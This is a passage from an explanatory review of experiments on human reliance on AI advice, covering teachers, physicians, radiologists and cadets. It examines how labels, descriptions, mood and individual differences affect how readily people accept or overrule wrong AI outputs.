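Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through a particular perception. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 0.22 of the 0.30-point effect (73%) and perceived responsibility for 0.14 (47%). The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers who thought the grader able usually thought it responsible too.

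The analysis is hard to reconcile with the ratings. It multiplies the link between the label and the rating by the link between the rating and the remaining error. If the AI label lowered ratings of ability, the product can be positive only if teachers who rated the grader as more able left less error, but the proposed explanation requires them to have left more. The paper describes the AI label as raising perceived ability in one passage, but in another it reports that teachers considered colleagues more able in both versions.

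Teachers may have overruled the harsh colleague more because they disapproved of the colleague, rather than because a strict AI impressed them. This explanation fits the ratings better, since teachers thought worse of a colleague who had marked harshly than of one who had marked leniently, but their ratings of the AI did not depend on the direction of its error. No group saw the 5 without a label, so the experiment cannot show whether teachers deferred more to the AI, less to the colleague, or both.

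The timing of the ratings adds to the doubt, because teachers gave them after choosing a mark. Someone who had just left the 5 in place might have rated the grader highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues themselves call this evidence suggestive.

Each teacher also marked only one exercise, and the suggested mark was never right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI label would make teachers more willing to accept harsh marks that students deserve. The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, so teachers' unwillingness to overrule the suggested mark probably explains much of the remaining error. In ordinary grading, where the right mark is less obvious, the label's effect could be larger or smaller. The effect also looked larger among younger and more technologically confident teachers, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about those comparisons.

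### An AI prediction or a familiar test

Danish physicians gave less weight to results from an AI tool than to results from a urine dipstick, a test they knew well. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 primary care physicians about six fictional patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the physician estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. The result came from a hypothetical AI tool for 179 physicians and from a dipstick for the other 193.

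The researchers gave both the same accuracy, with positive results for 80% of infected patients and negative results for 60% of uninfected ones. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% against 40%), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it should cut the odds to a third of what they were.

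The table applies this to a physician who starts at 50%. The last two rows show the new estimates implied by the researchers' model of how physicians responded.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

Physicians who used the dipstick gave estimates close to the correct calculation. Those who used the AI tool adjusted their estimates too little, mainly when the result was negative. Across all six patients, dipstick results moved estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and AI results moved them 7.6 points (41%) less.

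Much of that gap came from physicians who hardly used the AI tool. About 34% of physicians with the tool changed their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Physicians who did use the AI tool gave its positive results as much weight as positive dipstick results, but they still gave its negative results too little weight.

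This carried over into treatment. Physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.037). Positive results from the two sources were about equally likely to prompt a new prescription. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches physicians to use a negative dipstick to rule out infection. The physicians had no such rule for the AI tool, and seeing its accuracy figures did not make up for its absence.

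The experiment compares AI with a familiar test, not with a human adviser. Physicians might have been just as wary of a new test that did not use AI. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The AI tool drew on the patient's medical history and current dipstick result, and a physician might reasonably discount a prediction based partly on information they already had.

A later part of the experiment suggests that physicians were not reasoning this way. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. Those physicians should have treated the two results as weaker evidence, but they changed their estimates about as much as the others did (a difference of 0.2 points, p = 0.900).

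The fictional patients had no true diagnosis, so the experiment measures reliance, not the catch rate. Giving too little weight to a negative AI result leads to unnecessary antibiotics when the result is right but protects the patient when it is wrong.

How much people rely on AI advice may depend on who the alternative human adviser is. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people looked for fractures in X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from humans. The humans were said to be other participants in one experiment and trained radiologists in the next. The researchers expected people to be more averse to the AI's advice when the alternative was radiologists, because people would value an expert's advice more highly. By the same reasoning, the Greek teachers might have deferred less to the AI's harsh marks if the alternative had been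 a senior examiner instead of a colleague at their own level.

### The same system described as basic or advanced

The way an AI is described can matter even when everyone knows that the advice comes from an AI. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), 42 university students did a practice job interview and later rated how concise and how anxious their answers were, from 0 to 100. They then read about an AI system, saw its supposed ratings of their answers, and rated the answers again. The supposed AI ratings actually came from trained human coders, who used the same method for everyone.

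Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the system with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built it with a deep neural network trained on 63 million news articles. The descriptions also called the model "Basic" or "Advanced", and students had to pass a short quiz on them before continuing.

Students who read the advanced description gave final ratings closer to the system's (p = 0.007) and moved further towards them from their own earlier ratings (p = 0.004). They also agreed more with its written advice (p = 0.031) and were more willing to apply it (p = 0.044). The two results about ratings would remain significant after a strict correction for the six outcomes the researchers tested, but the two about written advice would not. Trust did not differ significantly, though with only 21 students in each group the study could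 easily have missed a moderate difference.

It is reasonable to rely more on a system that seems better, and people do the same with human advisers. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. It found that people moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 48% when it suggested high quality, and 37% when they had no information about quality.

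The false description misled the students, and some of its impressive details had little to do with the task. The "advanced" system had learned from just over 100 interview transcripts, fewer than the "basic" one. Still, the study can't show that relying more on the "advanced" system did any harm, because moving towards the coders' ratings may have improved the students' own.

### A detection score of 7% or 87%

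Universities use AI detectors, programs that estimate how much of a text an AI wrote. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) tested whether a detector's report affects how teachers judge the writing itself. They asked 214 university teachers to assess the same Chinese-language course paper on online education. Each teacher first saw a report from a fictitious detector that put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For some teachers, four stock sentences in the paper also appeared in red, with a prompt to review them.

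| Report | Score out of 100 | Language, out of 7 | Logical structure, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The 7% and 87% scores are different answers from the detector, not different framings of the same answer. A teacher who believes that an AI wrote most of a paper may have good reason to give less credit for originality. But the paper's logical structure is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, and teachers rated that lower too. Their belief about who wrote the paper seems to have affected all their ratings. Their answers to the nine questions about originality, language and structure were so similar that many teachers may have been giving one overall verdict.

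The highlighting comes closer to framing, since the paper and the detection score stayed the same. It lowered marks by nine points when the score was 87%, but by only 1.4 points when the score was 7%, and that smaller drop could be chance. Colour alone may not explain the effect, because the red sentences also appeared to show where the detector had found its evidence, and they came with different wording.

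The study had no group that marked the paper without a report, so the gap could come from harsher marking after the 87% score, more generous marking after the 7% score, or both. It also had no group that heard the same suspicion from a colleague, who might have influenced them just as much. Du and colleagues also note that they used two extreme scores and a single paper, and that teachers who know their students might react less strongly.

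### Why the effects point in different directions

| Study | What differed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Wrong mark from a colleague or an AI | More reliance on the AI when the mark was harsh, no clear difference when it was lenient |
| Huang and colleagues | Result from an AI tool or a familiar test | Less reliance on the AI, mainly when the result was negative |
| Chu and colleagues | Basic or advanced description of an AI | More reliance with the advanced description |
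| Du and colleagues | Low or high detection score, with or without highlighting | Lower marks with the high score, and lower still with highlighting |

These studies don't establish that people accept bad news from an AI more readily than good news, though the idea deserves a direct test. Greek teachers left the AI's harsh marks in place, but they were not clearly harder on lenient marks from the AI than on lenient marks from a colleague. Danish physicians gave the AI's reassuring results too little weight, but they responded about equally to good and bad news from it. Their mistake was failing to notice that a negative result was stronger evidence than a positive one. The university teachers marked a paper down after an unfavourable report, but their study did not test how they would have responded to a human's suspicion.

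The Greek and Danish results differ partly because the studies compared reliance on AI with reliance on different alternatives. The teachers' alternative was a colleague who had made an obvious mistake, while the physicians' was a test they had used for years. A hospital could get either result with the same software, depending on whether it compared the software with a junior doctor or a trusted blood test.

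Larger reviews also find that people's responses to AI depend on the setting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Responses varied with the kind of AI and its purpose, and the variation was wide enough that a new study could easily find a preference for AI.

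MIT Sloan describes another review, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. The Greek teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and several objected that it could not take a student's circumstances into account, so by that rule they should have resisted it. But the reviewed studies compared preferences, and the teachers' preferences did not predict what they did with a harsh mark.

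Labels can also have little effect. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants read health advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The stated source accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it.

A label or description can therefore change how readily people accept identical output, but the word "AI" is not enough to predict whether acceptance will rise or fall. It is also unclear whether labels help people tell good advice from bad, because every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong and the other three main experiments had no independent correct answer. If a new heading on the ECG printouts led physicians to reject more readings, the hospital would still need to know how many of the rejected readings were wrong.

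## Whether mood and emotion change reliance

Mood may affect how readily physicians accept software's reading of an ECG. If it does, a physician who has just argued with a colleague and one who has just received a thank-you card from a patient could catch errors at different rates, even with the same software, tracings and amount of time.

Psychologists call a feeling incidental when its cause is unrelated to the decision at hand, and integral when the decision itself causes it. When the physician reads a tracing, anger at the colleague is incidental, while anger at the software for missing a heart attack yesterday is integral and may be a reasonable response to its record. Most of the experiments below concern incidental feelings, which give the physician no evidence about whether a printout is right.

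### Why researchers expected an effect

The usual explanation is that people facing a complicated judgment ask themselves how they feel about it, and mistake a mood left over from something else for information about what they are judging. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), in *Feeling and Believing*, describe an earlier study in which people reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers first prompted them to think of the weather as the cause of their mood.

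Dunn and Schweitzer tested whether the same thing happens with trust. At a train station, 120 people wrote about the event that had made them happiest, saddest or angriest in their lives. They then rated their trust in a coworker or acquaintance from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.78 after happy memories, 5.06 after sad ones and 4.05 after angry ones, although none of the stories clearly involved the person they were rating.

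Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, so pleasantness alone can't explain these results. Dunn and Schweitzer propose that people usually blame anger on somebody, which makes leftover anger seem relevant to a judgment about another person. Sadness more often comes from circumstances. An experiment with 161 people supported this idea. Average trust was 5.74 after gratitude and 4.47 after anger, emotions people usually feel towards others. It was nearly identical after pride (5.12) and guilt (5.07), which people feel about themselves.

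Dunn and Schweitzer also found that emotions did not affect trust when people were aware of what had caused them, or when they knew the other person very well. A physician who knows why they are angry and has used the same software for years might therefore be fairly well protected from this effect. It is also unclear whether anger at a person would carry over to software. By this reasoning, it should only if the physician thinks of the software as something like a person. Happiness has no particular target, so it could affect any judgment, including one about software.

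### Gratitude, anger and human advice

Gino and Schweitzer (2008, *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*) tested whether emotions change how much people use advice. In two experiments, with 109 and 107 participants, people guessed the weight of three strangers from photographs. They then watched a film clip, less than four minutes long, of a man receiving an unexpected favour, a man being treated unfairly, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. After a short writing task, they guessed the same weights again, this time with estimates that supposedly came from another participant.

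The table shows the average weight of advice and the average error of the final guesses. Each cell lists the result from the first experiment, then the second.

| Emotion | Weight of advice | Final error, in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17, 0.18 | 19.4, 20.8 |
| Neutral | 0.27, 0.26 | 17.3, 18.7 |
| Gratitude | 0.55, 0.52 | 13.6, 15.5 |

In the second experiment, participants also rated their trust in the adviser. Grateful people trusted the adviser more than angry people did, and this accounted for most of the difference in how much they used the advice.

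Grateful participants ended up more accurate because the advice was good, always within ten pounds of the true weight. Bad advice would have reversed the result. Suppose a person weighs 150 pounds, a participant first guesses 160, and the adviser says 200. With the weights of advice from the first experiment, a grateful participant would move to 182 and an angry one only to 167. A reviewer of AI output who felt the same gratitude would catch a smaller share of the errors.

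These effects are surprisingly large. Gratitude doubled the weight of advice, adding 28 percentage points in the first experiment. In the meta-analysis of advice described earlier, people moved only 16 points further towards advisers who sounded good than towards those who sounded poor. It would be odd if a clip about a stranger's good fortune changed reliance more than the adviser's apparent quality did.

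The data are also in doubt. In a statement on *Blinded By Anger Or Feeling The Love*, Many Co-Authors' page about the source of the paper's data, Schweitzer reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments. Schweitzer never had the raw data and cannot reproduce the results. The blog Data Colada has reported evidence of fraud in other papers by Gino, who denies falsifying data. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the 2008 experiments, but they need an independent replication before anyone builds on them.

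In a later study, *Age, anger, and gratitude*, Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026) asked 132 adults of different ages to recall events that would make them angry, grateful or neither. The task did not produce the intended emotions, so the experiment could not test the original claim. The researchers instead compared people who happened to be in better or worse moods, and found no correlation between positive mood and use of advice.

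Napora's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Man, Machine, or Something in Between*, extended the question to AI advisers. Napora induced emotions in participants who were estimating numbers of coins, and measured how much weight they gave to advice. Participants gave more weight to an AI presented as "Sam the Owl" than to human advisers, but their emotions made little difference. Napora suggests that the induced emotions may have been too weak.

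### Two experiments with an X-ray screening aid

The best-known evidence that mood affects reliance on machines comes from *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (Merritt, 2011). Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. At five points during the task, Merritt measured how much they relied on the system, trusted it and liked it, and how accurate they thought they and the system were.

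Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. Of these measures, only liking significantly predicted reliance early on, and trust predicted it later. Participants' beliefs about the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. Merritt concluded that reliance may be less rational and more emotional than researchers had assumed.

This makes some sense, because people who have just started using a system have little evidence of its accuracy and may fall back on whether they like it. But Merritt used the videos to manipulate mood and did not separately manipulate liking or trust, so people who relied on the system more may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the videos. Beliefs about accuracy could also have affected reliance indirectly, by raising or lowering trust.

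Fifteen years later, a doctoral student whom Merritt supervised found no such effect in a similar study. In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Shirase (2026) tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear in people before they used an X-ray screening aid. The procedure worked for some of these emotions, but emotions had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. Participants' general propensity to trust, a lasting trait, strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at first.

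Shirase's result counts against the earlier finding, particularly the claim that happiness raises trust. It doesn't rule out a small effect on reliance, which is probably the most to expect if mood works through liking or trust. Suppose a cheerful video raises liking by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of liking raises reliance by 0.3 standard deviations. The video would then raise reliance by only 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

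### A smart speaker and two robots

Other experiments on machines have been far smaller. In *Manipulating trust of autonomous products with affective priming*, Liao and MacDonald (2019) showed people pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures before they asked a mock smart speaker ten set questions. The speaker played recorded answers, some more accurate or helpful than others. Participants rated each answer and reported whether it met their expectations, then rated their trust in the speaker at the end.

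The pictures had no significant effect on trust overall. But among people whose expectations the speaker had met, those who had seen pleasant or unpleasant pictures trusted it more than those who had seen neutral ones. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers study trust in autonomous products* reports that the researchers had expected sad people to be more suspicious. They were so surprised that they repeated the experiment and got the same result. The two runs had 63 participants in total. The later journal version, *Manipulating users' trust of autonomous products with affective priming* (2021), also reports an effect only among people whose expectations were met.

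The subgroup result is hard to interpret because participants saw the pictures before reporting whether the speaker had met their expectations. If the pictures influenced those reports, they also influenced who was in the subgroup, and the people being compared may have differed in other ways. The result also contradicts the idea that people mistake mood for information, since a bad mood should then have lowered trust.

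Perhaps the strength of a feeling, which psychologists call arousal, matters more than whether it is pleasant. In *Human Emotions in AI Explanations*, Thommes, Lammert and colleagues (2024) found that highly aroused people responded best to AI explanations that included some justification, with no similar pattern for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, described in Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure*, moderately aroused people seemed to examine AI recommendations most critically. That would fit the smart-speaker result only if the neutral pictures left people moderately aroused and the emotional ones did not. More critical people might also reject more correct recommendations, along with more wrong ones.

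Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, studied behaviour as well as trust. First, 48 students spent 12 minutes writing about a happy event, an angry one or the previous day's schedule, with 16 students in each group. Each student then took two drives in a simulated, partly automated car with a small humanoid robot beside them. The robot announced hazards and sometimes asked the driver to take control, which the driver could refuse. It was always right on one drive and got one detail in three wrong on the other.

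Emotion had no significant effect on any of the three trust scales or on how often drivers did what the robot asked. The finding in the paper's title is based on a single questionnaire item about "emotional investment" in the working relationship with the robot. Zieger and colleagues tested dozens of measures, so they could expect a few significant results by chance. With 16 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. Even the robot's mistakes did not significantly lower drivers' scores on the main trust scale.

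One result does bear on missed errors, because drivers who notice less of the road are less able to tell when the robot is wrong. The researchers paused the simulation and asked drivers what they could see, what was happening and what would happen next. Happy drivers scored 52%, compared with 72% for angry drivers and 71% for neutral ones.

But the drivers in the happy group may not have been especially happy. Their self-rated happiness rose from 3.93 to 4.40 out of 7 after the writing task, which was not a significant increase, and the neutral group had started at 4.56. The happy group's low scores could therefore reflect who happened to be in it.

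### Feelings about the advice itself

Research on incidental mood is easily confused with research on how people feel about an aid or its advice. Drzakowski let 253 undergraduates choose whether to use an automatic screener to find guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. Their feelings towards the screener affected whether they used it and whether they monitored it for errors. This is consistent with Merritt's finding about liking, but people can like a screener because it works well, so the result doesn't show that a good mood from elsewhere would have the same effect.

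Regret after bad advice is also an integral emotion. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine decisions about airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares turning out badly. An AI or a human expert gave the advice, and the person in the story followed or rejected it. Participants were much more willing to use the same source again after rejecting its advice than after following it.

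However, the advice always turned out to be right when it was rejected and wrong when it was followed, so participants may have preferred a source that had been right, whatever they felt about the outcome. The scales for regret and disappointment were also unreliable, and neither emotion differed significantly between people who had followed wrong advice from an AI and those who had followed wrong advice from an expert. The study therefore provides little evidence on how people respond to an AI's mistakes, and none on how already being in a bad mood affects a reviewer's reliance on AI.

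### How many missed errors mood could explain

No experiment with a machine has found that mood affects reliance nearly as strongly as it affected the use of advice in Gino and Schweitzer's experiments. An effect that large would make mood an important cause of missed errors. Merritt's result is the main evidence that mood affects reliance on machines, and the later study from the same university did not reproduce it.

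A small effect of mood would make reviewers miss few additional errors. Reviewer A from the earlier example catches half of the software's errors with a criterion of 0.82. If a good mood raised the criterion to 0.92 and left sensitivity unchanged, A would catch 46%, missing about one more error in every 25. Rare errors and hard cases can lower the catch rate far more, so a hospital investigating missed heart attacks should look at those first.

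Even if a hospital found that its physicians missed more errors on days when they felt low, mood might not be the reason. They may also have been busier on those days, or have slept badly, which can make people both irritable and inattentive. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change people's moods without changing their workload or tiredness, then measure how often they accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

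Most of the experiments also used simple aids, such as a fictitious X-ray screener, a speaker that played recorded answers, and scripted robots. Current AI models hold conversations and can respond to a user's mood, for example by reassuring someone who sounds anxious. People might respond to these models more as they do to a human adviser, which would make the research on anger and gratitude more relevant, but the experiments did not test this.

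## How much reviewers differ from one another

Suppose one physician catches seven of ten wrong ECG printouts on Monday and a colleague catches three. If each repeats their score on Friday, the first is probably the better reviewer, and the hospital might give that physician more of the work. If they swap scores, Monday's difference depended more on the day than on the physician.

Most of the experiments described so far tested each person in a single session, so researchers can't use them to distinguish these two situations. To find lasting differences, researchers have to test the same people at least twice, on different cases of similar difficulty, and check whether those who catch more errors the first time also catch more the second time. To find out how much one person changes, they have to observe that person under different conditions and vary the order of the conditions, so that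 they don't mistake the effect of practice for the effect of a condition.

### How much of the difference is luck

If every physician had the same 50% chance of catching each error, about 19% would catch four or five errors on a five-error test, and another 19% would catch one or none. A manager might praise the first group and retrain the second, even though the two groups differed only by luck.

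Longer tests reduce this problem. Let *m* be the average catch rate, *v* the variance of people's true catch rates, and *n* the number of errors in each test. The expected correlation between two tests of the same people is

correlation = *v* ÷ [*v* + (*m* × (1 − *m*) − *v*) ÷ *n*]

Suppose physicians catch 50% of errors on average, and their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall between 40% and 60%. Scores on two five-error tests would correlate at 0.17, while scores on two 50-error tests would correlate at 0.68. Experiments that show each participant a few wrong answers can therefore compare groups, but they can't identify which reviewers are good at catching errors.

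Luck also complicates data from real hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a large hospital system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Of the 389 radiologists in the data, 187 read scans after the software arrived. Some rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all.

That range probably exaggerates the lasting differences between radiologists. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the software flagged about 11% of scans, so the median radiologist would see roughly seven flagged scans in a full year. If all radiologists had the same 16% chance of rejecting a flag, about 30% of those with seven flagged scans would reject none of the flags, and about 9% would reject at least three of the seven (43%).

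Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also report the spread for each year after the introduction. The 5% of radiologists who rejected the most flags turned down at least 65% in the first year, 30% two years later and 50% by the end. But that 5% may have been different people each year, so these figures don't show whether the same radiologists stayed sceptical.

Radiologists as a group also rejected fewer flags over time, from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or become less careful, and some of the drop may be due to changes in staff. The data include no independent diagnosis, so they don't show whether a radiologist who rejected a flag caught an error or missed a clot.

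Two radiologists with the same rejection rate may also work differently. Those who hovered over the software's highlighted image least often (for 8% of flags) and those who did so most often (45%) both agreed with about 81% of flags. The group that hovered least may have been ignoring the software, while the group that hovered most may have been checking it closely. Radiologists in between, who hovered for about 26% of flags, agreed with 91%.

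### Cadets and the general public

Group comparisons avoid some of this noise, because luck tends to even out across many people. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had also attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a visual guide.

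Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and accuracy in practice rounds.

Kahn and colleagues found no similar difference in how often people rejected correct advice (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public). They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to follow good advice. However, the figures seem to count everyone who kept their answer, including people who already agreed with the AI. Roughly half of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice, so if all 229 of their "rejections" were real, they turned down nearly 90% of it. More likely, the cadets already had the right answer in most of those rounds. It remains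 unclear whether cadets were more or less reluctant than the public to accept a real correction.

The reason for the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Military training may have helped, but the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for practice accuracy may not fully remove that difference, because five rounds measure skill poorly. Cadets also changed their answers less often after advice from a human analyst, so they may simply have been more confident.

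### Professionals who resist good advice too

A similar gap appears between the art and dermatology experiments by Küper and colleagues that Liu reanalysed. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points among the non-experts and 7 among the professionals. The table shows how often people changed their minds.

| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 33% | 15% |
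| Gave up a wrong answer for correct advice | 31% | 10% |

The professionals were less than half as likely as the other group to abandon a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. But when their own answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they ignored the advice 90% of the time. Neither group switched more readily when the advice was good. The professionals' smaller loss therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch rather than a better ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

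Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Dermatology advice might be easier to resist than art advice regardless of expertise, and the dermatology participants were older (44 on average, compared with 30). To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give experts and non-experts the same cases, as Nourani and colleagues did with insects, but measure caught errors instead of trust.

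### Too little weight, and sometimes in the wrong direction

Reluctance to use AI doesn't protect people from its mistakes. The clearest demonstration is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They reported the probability that the patient had each condition. Sometimes they saw predictions from an AI image classifier, and sometimes the patient's clinical history.

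In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients with and without each kind of information, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This let the researchers compare each radiologist's own judgments of the same patient, instead of comparing different radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, who could have been wrong in some cases.

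Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing benefit with a model of how radiologists update their estimates. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. The version that fitted best was

new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

A radiologist whose evidence is independent of the AI's should give both terms a weight of 1. Radiologists actually gave the AI's evidence a weight of about 0.25, so they used it too little. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

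The two mistakes can have opposite effects. The table applies the formula to two invented patients who may have a condition that affects 10% of patients. The "correct" column shows how often patients like these would have it.

| | Radiologist alone | AI's prediction | Correct estimate from both | Radiologist after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 20% | 90% | 80% | 48% |
| Patient 2 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 59% |

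For patient 1, the radiologist moves their estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough. For patient 2, the radiologist has reason to lower their estimate of 50%, because the AI predicts only 30% from the same X-ray. They raise it instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate and looks like further evidence of disease, even though they have already counted the same shadow. If they had given the AI more weight while still counting the shadow twice, they would have ended up even further from the truth.

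People can rely on AI too little on average and still make errors by following its advice, because a small influence is enough to change the decision of someone who is already close to the threshold between treating and not treating.

The results fit this account. In about 25% of assessments, the model predicted that the AI would help, and radiologists' estimates moved 9.5 percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. In another 23%, it predicted harm, and estimates moved 4.2 points further away. In the remaining 52%, it made no clear prediction, and estimates moved 3.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. The AI's predictions helped most when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure.

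About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Luck alone would make about half of them look better even if the AI made no difference to anyone, so this figure alone doesn't show that some radiologists use AI well and others use it badly. The researchers also estimated separate weights for each radiologist, and these varied around the average. Differences in basic skill are easier to see. Roughly one radiologist in five was more accurate than the AI and would do worse by deferring to it on every case.

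### Four medical settings

Clinicians can also differ because of the work they do. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues compare four experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their minds. The paper reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although its listed group sizes add up to 314.

The automation bias score compares the odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. The self-anchoring score compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds of accepting the correction. On either score, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response. The last column is a rough calculation from the published rates of agreement and error, and assumes the AI was as accurate on these cases as stated.

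| Setting | Clinicians | AI's accuracy | Automation bias | Self-anchoring | AI errors overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 | about 68% |
| ECG | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 | about 29% |
| Spine X-ray | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 | about 87% |
| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 | about 55% |

The MRI radiologists rarely gave up a correct answer, but they also tended to keep their wrong ones. Alone, they were right 79% of the time, about as often as the AI, so they had little reason to trust its answers over their own. The ECG readers overruled the fewest AI errors, even though their automation bias score was also well below 1. They were right only 56% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, so many of them had probably already misread the tracings. The same problem appears in the fourth row of the 100-case example, where the physician and the software made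 the same mistake.

The orthopaedists reading spine X-rays changed their answers after 24% of recommendations, more than any other group, and still overruled most of the AI's errors. But seven people read the same 12 images, so the result depends on two or three images that the AI got wrong. Campagner and colleagues' pooled averages mostly describe endoscopy, because about 12,000 of the decisions came from that setting. The experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy and in how they presented its advice, so medical specialty may not explain why their results differ.

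### Choosing reviewers by experience or attitude

Hospitals may not be able to pick good reviewers by their years of experience or their accuracy without AI. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did resist wrong suggestions better, but there were only five of them. In the larger lung-clot sample, agreement with the software's flags had no clear relationship with years since medical school. Agarwal and colleagues, who also had a larger sample, cite a separate analysis of their data in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained from using it.

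Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked again at the same 227 radiologists and found a pattern after considering their accuracy without AI together with their calibration, meaning how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% confident on average is well calibrated.

Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI (p = 0.005). Among radiologists of similar accuracy, better calibrated ones gained more (p = 0.026). Both effects were small. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with a difference in the gain of 0.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.5 for calibration. Neither effect was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

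The reviewers who gain most from AI also may not be the best at catching its errors. A weak radiologist makes many mistakes that the AI can correct, but is less likely to have the right reading when the AI is wrong. A hospital that chose the reviewers who benefited most from the software could end up with the people least able to correct it. Choosing reviewers for their calibration is more promising, since a reviewer who knows when they are likely to be right should know better when to object. But Martin did not separately measure how people responded to wrong predictions.

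The evidence on attitudes is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything the researchers varied. In Kahn and colleagues' data, neither attitudes to AI nor knowledge and experience of it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The Greek teachers' age and confidence with technology seemed to matter, but only in comparisons that the researchers treat with caution.

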